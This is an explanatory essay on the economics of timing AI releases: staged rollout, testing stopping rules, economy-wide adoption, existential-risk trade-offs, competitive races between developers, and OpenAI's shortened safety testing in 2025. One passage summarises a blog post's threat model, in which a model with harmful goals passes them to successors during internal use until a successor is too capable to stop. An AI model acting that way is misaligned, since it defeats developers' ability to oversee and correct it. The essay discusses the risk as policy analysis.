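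Yet in Gans's own model, a small trial is never the best choice when release is reversible. If a tenth of users get the product and the chance that it is unsafe is 20% (p = 0.2), society loses 0.04 on average. A first period without harm lowers that chance only to about 18%, and releasing for another period is worthwhile only below 17%. Society therefore stops the release anyway, and the information from the trial is useless. A trial is worthwhile only if it includes at least a quarter of users, and releasing to everyone is better still.

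This result comes from assuming that a tenth of the users reveal only a tenth of the faults. For many kinds of fault, they would reveal far more. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, and the first tenth of its users send 100 million requests, the fault should occur about a hundred times. Suppose the first stage exposes 90% of unsafe products. Staged release is then worth 1.36 if the developer can withdraw the product, compared with 1.2 for releasing to everyone at once. If the developer cannot withdraw it from people who already have it, staged release is worth 1.18 and full release −0.8.

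A small trial is much less useful for detecting harms that depend on scale. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may seem harmless in the short term but change behaviour more broadly once it is in general use. Giving a thousand students a chatbot will not show what happens to examinations when every student has one. A developer that gives early access only to people it trusts also learns little about how criminals would use the model.

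In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm can expand its technology but never shrink it. The firm learns from both expansion and the passage of time, and neither necessarily substitutes for the other. A side effect may become visible only after enough time at a large enough scale, so a brief wide release and a long narrow one could both miss it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot might be such an effect, since it could take months to develop and be too rare to show up in a small trial.

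Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit on how far the firm can expand at each date, which a regulator raises as reassuring evidence comes in. The regulator need not know everything the firm knows. If the firm expands more slowly than the limit allows, it does so to keep its options open, and society has at least as strong a reason to want the delay. They prove that this limit gives society the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences their model allows the firm to have.

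The proof assumes a firm at least as willing to take risks as society, which in Choi and colleagues' terms means that its liability is no more than D/(1 + C). The proof does not cover an overcautious firm, but limiting expansion would not help there anyway, because a limit can only slow a release.

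## How long should society be willing to wait, and how long would a firm?

Society should test a product for another month as long as the expected harm that the month's testing prevents exceeds the benefit lost by the delay. Testing tends to find the easiest faults first, so each further month usually prevents less harm than the one before, while the benefit lost each month stays about the same. A firm applies the same rule, but it compares the expected liability that testing prevents with the profit lost by the delay.

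### A month at a time

The numbers in this example are invented. A product has a 30% chance of being unsafe (p = 0.3), and an unsafe product does harm of 10 (D = 10). Each month of testing finds a fifth of the unsafe cases still undetected. Society loses 0.1 on average for each month of delay. The firm collects half of the benefit, so it loses 0.05 a month, and it is liable for 1 of the 10 in harm.

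The first month of testing has a 6% chance (a fifth of 30%) of catching an unsafe product, so it prevents 0.6 in expected harm. That leaves a 24% chance that the product is unsafe and undetected. The second month has a 4.8% chance (a fifth of 24%) of catching it, so it prevents 0.48, and each later month prevents four-fifths as much as the one before.

| Month of testing | Harm prevented | Liability the firm avoids |
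|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.101 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.081 | 0.008 |
| Cost of a month's delay | 0.10 to society | 0.05 to the firm |

Society would test for nine months before release, but the firm would test for only one, because a second month would reduce its liability by 0.048 and its profit by 0.05. If the firm releases after one month, the expected harm is 2.4. Eight more months of testing would reduce that to 0.4 but forgo 0.8 in benefit, so the early release leaves society worse off by about 1.2.

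A liability of 5, which meets Choi and colleagues' agreement condition when C = 1, would make the firm wait nine months. Full liability of 10 would make it wait twelve, three more than society wants.

Slower testing lengthens the best wait only up to a point. If each month of testing found half of the remaining unsafe cases, society would stop after four months, and if it found a tenth, after eleven. But if it found a twentieth, the best wait would fall to eight months, and if it found a fiftieth, even the first month wouldn't be worthwhile, because it would prevent only 0.06 in harm. Society would then have to release the product on present knowledge or drop it. Gans's objection to delay concerns the extreme case, in which the laboratory finds nothing.

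The rule uses average losses from delay, calculated before testing starts, and counts only what society and the firm lose if the product is safe. If society instead lost a fixed 0.1 and the firm a fixed 0.05 for each month of testing, society would test for ten months and the firm for two. Looking only one month ahead also makes an experiment that takes three months to produce any result seem worthless, so all three months have to be weighed together. The rule determines when to stop testing, but not whether the product is worth releasing. After nine months of testing, the remaining expected harm of 0.4 equals about four months' benefit, so a product that would become obsolete within four months of release should not be released.

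### How fast should a whole economy adopt AI?

The example has one product and one release date. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Acemoglu and Lensman work out how quickly an entire economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI.

Their model economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or cyberattacks that halt production. If so, the disaster strikes at an unknown date and harms every sector using the technology at the time. Some of these sectors can go back to the old technology, but others are stuck with the new one. For example, the authors suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

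Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will ever happen. In the paper's numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the two technologies suit every sector equally well, the condition is

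N − O > ms[O/(i − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(i − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which the two technologies improve. m is the chance that a disaster strikes within the year, and s is the chance that the sector is then stuck. A disaster does damage each year of d times the new technology's output, and i is the discount rate. The bracket adds up, over all future years, the output from the old technology that a stuck sector can no longer produce and the amount by which damage exceeds its output from the new one.

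Adoption should therefore be gradual. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch first, and more dangerous ones follow as m falls and the new technology's advantage grows. The path is also typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. When the chance of disaster halves, the damage society can risk roughly doubles, so later falls in that chance open up more sectors than earlier ones.

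In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, and a stuck sector suffers damage of between one and five times its output. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Their formulas give the dates below. The firms' dates assume that a firm bears only the square root of the damage, so if society would lose four times a sector's output, the firm would lose twice that output.

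| Years until the switch | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors, society's choice | 18 | 9 |
| Half of sectors, society's choice | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors, society's choice | 43 | 59 |
| Half of sectors, firms' choice | 27 | 33 |
| All sectors, firms' choice | 31 | 40 |

Society should start adopting the faster-improving technology sooner, because its benefits overtake those of the old technology earlier, but should take longer to complete the adoption. Damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so a sector stuck with it has more to lose. With a 4% discount rate, losses that grow at 2.6% a year add up to 71 times the first year's loss, while losses that grow at 3.8% add up to 500 times. A delay of a few years matters little compared with losses that large. In the table's example, the slower-improving technology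 should be the more widespread of the two from about year 22.

The 59-year figure is less reliable than the reasoning behind it, because the model assumes that growth of 3.8% continues forever, and that rate is very close to the 4% discount rate. The conclusion also depends on the damage being large. If a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth, the sector would eventually use the technology anyway, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt more of it. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can be right if regulation prevents the misuse.

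Because firms ignore part of the damage, they complete the switch 12 years early in one of the table's cases and 19 years early in the other. They may also switch in the wrong order. The paper's example is AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so a sector that ought to wait longest could be among the first to switch. Firms in the model are never too cautious, though, because each keeps its sector's entire output as profit.

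### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Society in Acemoglu and Lensman's model cares only about average results and values an extra dollar equally whether people are poor or already very rich. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) shows how much this assumption matters when the possible harm is human extinction.

In Jones's simpler model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. How long society should run it depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a curvature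 of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% and taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not start at all with either curvature.

At a curvature of 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption. If present welfare is set at 6, the ceiling for a curvature of 2 is 7. Even infinite wealth could then add only one-sixth to the value of being alive, and few people would accept a high risk of death for that gain.

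In Jones's more detailed model, adopting the AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and people who turn it down still get 2% richer each year. The table gives the highest risk that society should accept.

| Curvature | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
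| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the utility function has higher curvature, longer lives justify far more risk than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends heavily on AI's contribution to medicine.

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer, although he notes that this may be the best course. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and assumes that AI brings 30% growth. The pause improves welfare only when the curvature of utility is low and either society discounts the future lightly or the pause cuts risk by the larger amount. It adds 3.27% to the value of the future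 in the best case, and where it reduces welfare, the loss is at most about 0.4%. People with low curvature are the most willing to gamble, so they would run the AI for longest and benefit most from a lower risk in each year.

### People who die during the wait

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a case against a long delay in launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

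Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching. When safety research can lower the risk, Bostrom uses a version of the stopping rule in which the cost of delay is the chance of dying before the launch, about 2.5% a year. Take an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But someone who dies in that year misses a launch they had about an 80% chance of surviving, and 80% of 2.5% is also 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is only eight months. Bostrom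 calculates the best wait for a wide range of cases, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in the monthly example, the longest waits come at moderate rates of progress. Discounting the future by 3% a year makes distant centuries of extra life count for less and usually lengthens the wait. For example, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

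Bostrom favours developing a system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, because he expects safety research to move fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. If tests provide information about the risk, he recommends basing the launch date on the results, launching soon if they are good and continuing to work if they are not. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also make people unwilling to accept a later one that mattered.

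The argument does not apply well to ordinary AI products. Delaying a chatbot by three months leads to deaths only if the chatbot itself would have saved lives, or if the delay also holds back treatments that later systems would make possible. Estimates of deaths caused by delay in other industries are for products that affect health or road safety much more directly.

### What the developer does in the meantime

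A developer that delays a model's public release can still use the model internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post, argues that this can make delay dangerous. The developer can use the model to help build a more capable successor. This widens the gap between what the developer has and what the public knows about, so the next release brings a larger jump in capability that people have had less chance to prepare for. Meanwhile, a few people in one company have sole use of the most powerful AI.

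The greater risk, according to the post, is that a model with harmful goals could pass them on to its successors during this internal use. By the time the developer tested a successor for release, that successor might be too capable for anyone to stop. The post therefore recommends delaying public release only if the developer also slows internal use and development.

The stopping rule should include these costs. If the growing gap added another 0.05 to the monthly cost in the invented example, society would stop testing after seven months instead of nine. The gap would probably widen during the wait, so the monthly cost should rise over time.

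The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release lets rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research. Its argument also complicates Bostrom's proposal that the developer pause between building a system and releasing it widely. The developer could use the system during that time to build the next one, so the two proposals are compatible only if the pause covers that work too.

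### Why the authors disagree

Bostrom explicitly counts only people alive today. In an earlier paper he counted everyone who might ever live, and found that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to excluding future people because many people alive today care about them. He also doubts that most people would accept anything like Bostrom's risks for the chance of a thousand-year life, and thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such risks.

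Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, with a curvature of 2 and AI that brings infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones is comparing adoption with permanent refusal. A delay of 50 years would give up only a small part of a very long future, so someone who accepted the 91% risk could still prefer to wait if waiting made the AI safer.

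The papers also differ on whether society can undo the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, half of the sectors can return to the old technology after a disaster. If nine in ten could, full adoption of the slower-growing technology should take about 22 years instead of 43. Extinction is irreversible, but Bostrom argues that this alone doesn't justify the longest wait, because deaths during the wait are irreversible too. Irreversibility favours waiting only when the harm from release is harder to undo than the harm from delay. That is probably true of a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon, but much less clear for a cure.

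How fast safety knowledge grows may matter most, but all of these authors assume a rate instead of measuring it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns whether the technology is dangerous simply by waiting, and never makes it safer. Jones allows no progress at all. In Bostrom's table, with an initial risk of 20%, it is best not to wait if the risk falls by 1% a year, and best to wait 2.6 years if it halves every year. People who disagree only about this rate could therefore disagree about a two-year pause.

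A firm doesn't count most of these costs, including the costs of delay. In the invented example, if a month's delay cost society 0.5 instead of 0.1, society would also stop testing after one month, so the firm liable for only 1 would release at the right time. At 0.7 a month, society would not want to test at all, and the same firm would release a month too late.

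## Does competition make firms release sooner or later?

Competition can make firms release sooner or later. A firm has a reason to release before its rival if it expects to keep the customers it wins first, and a reason to wait if it can learn from the rival's mistakes. Choi and colleagues study both incentives by adding a second firm to their model. In the one-firm version, the firm only has to compare the profit it loses by testing with the liability that testing avoids. With a rival, it also has to guess what the rival will do.

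### Two firms in one market

The firms are identical, and each decides in the first period whether to release its product or test it. If both release, they split the customers equally, so each earns half the profit if its product is safe and pays half the liability if it isn't. A firm that releases alone gets all the customers, and with them the full profit or the full liability. Harm to society is also proportional to a product's share of customers, so two unsafe products with half the market each do the same total harm, D, as one with the whole market.

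Releasing a product shows everyone, including the rival, whether it is safe, but test results stay private. If only one firm releases and its product proves safe, the other firm can still enter in the second period, but the first keeps a share k of the customers, where k is more than half. If the first firm's product proves unsafe, the other firm can have the market to itself.

The two products may share the same faults, and r measures how closely their risks are linked. The chance that both are unsafe is p² + rp(1 − p). With p = 0.3, both products are safe 49% of the time if the risks are independent (r = 0) and 70% of the time if they are perfectly linked (r = 1). Choi and colleagues expect the link to be strong in AI, because developers build their systems in similar ways and adapt many of them from a few underlying models.

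A firm that waits can therefore learn from its own test and from what happens to its rival's customers. With p = 0.3, q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, a passed test lowers the chance that the firm's product is unsafe from 30% to about 8%. If the rival's product has also proved safe, the chance falls to 3%. If the rival's product has done harm, the chance is 27%, still slightly below the original 30%. Once r exceeds about 0.55, harm from the rival's product raises the chance above 30% even though the firm's own product passed its test.

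### A race that both firms lose

In this example, the test is perfect (q = 1), p = 0.3, L = 3, k = 0.9, r = 1, and the two periods count equally. A firm without rivals would test first, because its first-period profit of 0.7 is less than its expected liability of 0.9. Two firms acting together would wait for the same reason. The table shows what one firm earns when each decides for itself.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
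|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Firm releases | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Each firm earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release in a race to the bottom and earn 0.25 each, although each would have earned 0.35 if both had waited.

Choi and colleagues separate two motives for releasing. If the rival is waiting, a firm can get ahead by releasing, which raises its expected payoff from 0.35 to 0.43, a gain of 0.08. If the rival is releasing, the firm fears missing out, and joining in raises its expected payoff from 0.07 to 0.25, a gain of 0.18. In both cases, releasing in the first period gains the firm 0.4 of the later market if the products are safe, which is worth 0.28 on average. The fear of missing out is the stronger motive here because a firm that releases alone bears the whole expected first-period loss of 0.2, while two firms that release together bear 0.1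 each.

The result depends on k, which measures how many customers stay with the firm that releases first. With k = 0.6, a lone releaser earns 0.22 and the firm left waiting earns 0.28, so both wait. When k is between about 0.64 and 0.79, both firms waiting and both releasing are each stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone, so each waits only if it expects the other to wait.

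*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Players who fell behind turned to the riskier kind. That fits the fear of missing out better than the wish to get ahead, although people playing a game have much less at stake than a company does.

Setting liability at the right level for a single firm doesn't prevent a race between two. Suppose C = 1 and D = 6. A liability of 3 meets the agreement condition, D/(1 + C), so a single firm would wait when society wants it to. Two competing firms still release early, which leaves society with 1.0 instead of 1.4. Liability would have to exceed 4.2 here before waiting became the only stable outcome.

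Better tests don't make these firms wait either. At q = 0.8, each firm would earn about 0.19 if both waited and 0.25 if both released, so they do better by releasing together. With a perfect test, each would earn 0.35 if both waited, but each still earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release, and each earns 0.10 less than if both had waited.

Choi and colleagues also consider firms that compete on price. They find that when the first-mover advantage is strong, a small fall in profits from competition makes a race more likely. In the example, if sharing the market cut profits by a fifth, both firms would still release. Each would earn 0.11, which is 0.17 less than the 0.28 it would earn if both waited. Without the cut in profits, the race would cost each firm 0.10.

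Competition doesn't affect timing when firms would release immediately even without a rival. If liability in the example were 1 instead of 3, each firm would earn 0.55 if both released immediately and 0.35 if both waited. Society might still lose heavily, but it would lose just as much with one firm.

### Why similar products make the race worse

A head start is valuable only if both products turn out to be safe. If just one is safe, its maker is the only seller in the second period, whether or not it released first. The more alike the products are, the more often a firm with a safe product will face a rival whose product is also safe, and the more it gains from having already signed up the customers.

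Suppose the two firms in the race have independent risks (r = 0). The head start is then worth 0.4 × 0.49, or 0.196, just less than the 0.2 that a lone releaser expects to lose in the first period. If both firms wait, each earns 0.455, while a firm that released alone would earn 0.451, so waiting is stable, but only barely. If the rival releases, a firm earns 0.355 by releasing too and 0.259 by waiting, so releasing together is also stable.

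Two firms in this position could either wait indefinitely or start racing because of a rumour. Choi and colleagues mostly assume that firms settle on the outcome that is better for both. They point out that without this assumption, races driven by fear of missing out become possible in many more cases.

### When each firm waits for the other to go first

Now suppose the product is riskier (p = 0.6), L = 1, and the test catches three-quarters of unsafe products (q = 0.75). The first firm to release keeps just over half of the customers (k = 0.55), and the other firm learns everything about its own product from the first firm's experience (r = 1).

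| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.069 | 0.18 |
| Firm releases | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If its rival releases, a firm does best to wait and learn from that release. It avoids liability, finds out for certain whether its own product is safe, and takes 45% of the market if it is. A firm also does better to wait if its rival is waiting, because releasing alone is worth almost nothing. Both firms therefore wait, and neither gets the information it hoped to gain from the other's release. Each earns 0.069, compared with 0.10 if both had released.

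One release would be enough, because the products are identical and a second release would add no information. A lone release brings the two firms 0.20 in total, the same as a joint one. The firm that released first would earn about 0.05 less than if both waited, while its rival would earn about 0.11 more, so the rival could pay it to go first and still gain. A stronger first-mover advantage would also solve the problem. With k = 0.7, one firm releases while the other waits, and the firms lose nothing in total.

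The firms' delay may still be good for everyone else. With C = 1, society's payoff is 1.6 − 0.6D if both firms release at once and about 0.8 − 0.26D if both test first. At D = 2, where the liability of 1 meets the agreement condition, the delay lowers society's payoff by 0.125. Society gains from the delay once D exceeds about 2.4, and above about 3.05 it does best with no release at all. A regulator who wants to encourage the first release would need to be confident that D is small.

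Firms can also wait for each other when their risks are unrelated. A rival that releases a risky product will probably have to withdraw it, and Choi and colleagues show that the hope of inheriting its customers can be enough to keep a firm from releasing in the first period. The waiting firm is then free-riding on its rival's exit, since it learns nothing about its own product from the rival's failure.

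Economists studied this kind of waiting long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999), each player repeatedly chooses between a familiar option and a risky one. Everyone sees the results, so information is a public good and each player is tempted to leave the experiments to others. But a player may also experiment more now because good results will persuade others to experiment later, and everyone will learn from those experiments.

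Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study a version in which a good risky option pays off after a random delay. They find that players experiment too little in every equilibrium where their choices depend only on how likely they currently think the risky option is to be good. In some of these equilibria, players switch back and forth between experimenting and free-riding.

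Choi and colleagues' model has only two periods, so a firm that releases in the first cannot encourage a later experiment it could learn from. AI developers release new models repeatedly, and each may learn something from the others' next release. The two-period model could therefore overstate how long firms would hold back. The model also starts with two finished products, but real developers rarely finish at the same time, and the first to finish may have no rival to wait for.

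### How the result changes as the risk rises

Choi and colleagues set L = 1 for the general case, with imperfect tests and partly related risks. Below p = 0.5, both firms release immediately, and they could not earn more by agreeing to wait. Above 0.5, the likely mistake depends on k.

| Share kept by the first firm | Race possible | Too little early release possible | No conflict between the firms |
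|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 | p from 0.50 to 0.55 | p from 0.55 to 0.73 | p above 0.73 |
| k = 0.9 | p from 0.50 to 0.64 | p from 0.64 to 0.73 | p above 0.73 |

At moderate risk, a firm will accept an expected first-period loss to get ahead. As the risk rises, the loss grows and learning from a rival's release becomes more attractive than a head start, so the firms hold back even where releasing together would be profitable. At very high risk, neither firm would release in the first period even if they could agree on a joint plan. The ranges show where each mistake can occur, but whether it does also depends on q and r. Closer links between the firms' risks usually make both mistakes more likely.

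The boundaries depend on liability. In the first example, where L = 3, the firms were jointly better off not releasing immediately once p exceeded 0.25. Choi and colleagues judge both mistakes, racing and hesitating, by the firms' combined profit. When D is large and the two periods count equally, any first-period release is bad for society, so society loses from every race but not from the firms' hesitation.

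Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also found that competing developers skip safety work against their collective interest only in a middle range of risk. In their model, developers who skip this work move faster but risk a setback in which they lose everything. Suppose skipping it makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the winner's prize is large and can be won soon. Developers as a group then do better by working safely once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but they tend to do so only once it exceeds 78%.

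Between those levels, a developer that cuts corners can take the whole prize from a careful one, so careful work dies out even though all the developers would be better off with it. Outside that range, what benefits each developer also benefits the group, and rules against corner-cutting would be either unnecessary or harmful. But the model counts only the competing developers and leaves out customers and bystanders, so an outcome that is good for the group may still be bad for society.

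### Would it help if firms shared their test results?

An unsafe product can be more likely to reach the market when two cautious firms develop it than when one does. In the waiting example, a single firm testing an unsafe product misses the fault and releases it 25% of the time. If two firms separately test identical unsafe products, at least one misses the fault about 44% of the time. That firm releases the product even if the other has found the fault but not disclosed it.

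If the firms shared their results and released only if the product passed both tests, the fault would get through about 6% of the time. Each firm would then earn 0.18 instead of 0.069, which is also more than the 0.10 from releasing at once. Sharing adds nothing, however, if both tests miss the same faults.

Sharing evidence may do less good when firms are racing each other. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, study firms that receive separate evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. When the firms are identical and the winner takes everything, competition eliminates all the gains, so the amount of evidence they disclose doesn't affect welfare. When some firms disclose more than others, a policy that pushes all of them to disclose can backfire, especially if competition is severe.

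In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, secrecy has a benefit because it makes firms slower to invest. A firm that is about to invest first has to consider that its rival may be holding back because it has privately found bad news. They call this the winner's curse. Firms that worry about it gather more evidence before investing, so a rule that made every test result public would remove one of their reasons for caution. An AI developer whose product has passed its own tests might likewise hesitate if a competitor hasn't released a similar one. However, the model doesn't include harm to anyone outside the firms, so it can't show whether disclosure would make the public better off.

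### Does a shared disaster stop a race?

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms are liable only for harm caused by their own products. But if the harm is severe enough, everyone suffers, whoever caused it. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that in this case the size of the disaster has no effect on a race.

Tan's model has two players, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gets a share k of a prize worth V if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both players suffer D. Since a player that holds back suffers D as well, D cancels out when the players compare leading with following. They race once

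V > I / [(2k − 1)(1 − p)]

Deployment is worthwhile for the leader only at a higher value:

V > (I + pD) / [k(1 − p)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that I = 0.7, p = 0.3, k = 1 and D = 10. The players then race for any prize worth more than 1, but leading has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 5.3. If D rises to 100, the second threshold rises to about 44 and the first stays at 1. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region.

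The same reasoning leads Tan to doubt the common expectation that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of catastrophe, would slow the race. In the model, an accident that makes both players fear a larger D has no effect unless it leads governments to change the payoffs.

An accident could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. A player that puts the risk of disaster at 25% with its own system and 35% with its rival's gains an extra 0.1 × D by going first, where D is the harm a disaster would cause. If an accident raises the player's estimate of D, the player has a stronger reason to go first.

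Although D cancels out of the decision to race, a warning shot could still discourage racing, because it would probably raise p too, and p affects that decision. If an accident raised p from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example, the prize needed to start a race would rise from 1 to 1.75. That would prevent races for prizes between those two values, but not for larger ones.

Tan also considers imposing a private penalty on the leader, on top of the shared disaster. When the winner takes everything, the paper's formula for the smallest sufficient penalty gives zero. This cannot be right, because the players race when there is no penalty. Solving the paper's condition instead gives a penalty equal to D.

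A more basic limitation is that Tan's players choose between leading and following. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the rival deploys at the same level of risk, so holding back cannot make anyone safer. If holding back could lead the rival to wait too, both would gain time to reduce the risk, and D would matter again.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms always race. When it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, keeping pace is the only stable outcome.

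For example, suppose racing together raises two firms' profits by 10% a year, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and being ahead of safety carries the same yearly risk of disaster however large the gap. If both firms keep pace with safety, they give up 5 percentage points of profit growth but avoid the risk. Together, they are better off doing this once the yearly risk exceeds 5%. But each firm could earn extra profit by pulling ahead of the other, so racing can continue at risks where both would prefer to slow down.

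The models disagree because a pause by one firm has different effects in each. In Tan's model, the rival deploys and the danger is unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader's pause reduces the danger at once, and a follower that catches up doesn't add to it, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is easier when safety research moves faster and firms care more about the future. It is harder when a firm's internal models stay hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

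Rivalry is only one source of haste in these models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into discounting of the future, the hazard a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize.

### How strong is the first-mover advantage in AI?

Whether the firms race depends heavily on k, which Choi and colleagues assume rather than estimate. One way to judge k is by the share of customers who would never leave the first firm. Suppose the remaining customers divide equally between the two products. In the first example, both firms then wait if less than about 29% of customers are locked in. A race is possible above that share and unavoidable above about 57%.

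Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large advantage. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and a better model attracts more users. Competition authorities in Portugal and Britain have pointed to this feedback, which is most useful for unusual requests that developers would struggle to anticipate. Customers may also find it hard to leave an AI assistant that has learned their habits, or to rebuild software that depends on a particular model. Some users' attachment to GPT-4o suggests that habit matters, although they were resisting a move to another model from the same company.

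Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom Choi and colleagues cite, argue that the feedback is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when a model soon stops learning much from additional users.

Two of the other advantages that Choi and colleagues list do not clearly reward early release. A better model can help its developer build the next one, but the developer can use it internally for that without releasing it. The rising cost of training favours large developers whether or not they release first, though early sales may help pay for the next model. Both advantages are reasons to speed up development, and they should count towards k only to the extent that they depend on having outside customers.

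How long a lead lasts matters as much as its size. If the first firm kept 90% of customers for only half of the second period and then an equal share, its average share would be 70%, and the firms in the example would no longer be certain to race. If the lead lasted a quarter of the period, the average would be 60%, and both firms would wait.

Technical leads in AI can be short. DeepSeek, for example, matched OpenAI's o1 in about four months. If customers had moved as soon as a comparable model appeared, and each product sold for 16 months after the rival arrived, a four-month lead would correspond to an average k of about 0.6.

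But customers don't always switch when competitors catch up. ChatGPT was still the most widely used chatbot in 2025, long after competitors had matched the model it launched with. Its popularity is imperfect evidence of lock-in, since OpenAI had kept improving the product and some users would have chosen it anyway. Business customers who can send each request to whichever model is cheapest are probably much easier to win back than people who have used the same assistant for years. A developer may therefore have good reason to race for assistant users but little reason to race for these business customers.

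The firms' beliefs about k may matter more than its true value, because they have to choose before they can observe it. If each firm thinks 60% of customers will stay with whichever releases first, both will release early in the example, even if the true figure is 20%. Because they release together, they end up with equal shares, and neither sees what happens to a firm that releases second.

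## What do AI developers' own release decisions show?

Outsiders cannot see what an AI company's managers believe about their rivals, so evidence of hasty release has to come from the release dates developers choose and the reasons they give. Whether a product later caused harm is poor evidence on its own, because that depends on luck as well as on whether the release was a sensible risk given what the developer knew.

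Showing that private incentives brought a release forward would require evidence that the firm could have obtained more safety information, that it knew this, and that a rival's timing or the prospect of lost revenue changed the date. Evidence about motive is the scarcest, because a firm gains nothing by announcing that it released a product early to beat a rival. Even if all three were shown, a delay might not have been better for society, because users also lose by waiting.

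### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, after previously allowing months. Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough as the company came under pressure to release quickly. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before launching it in 2023, but some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. One person who worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

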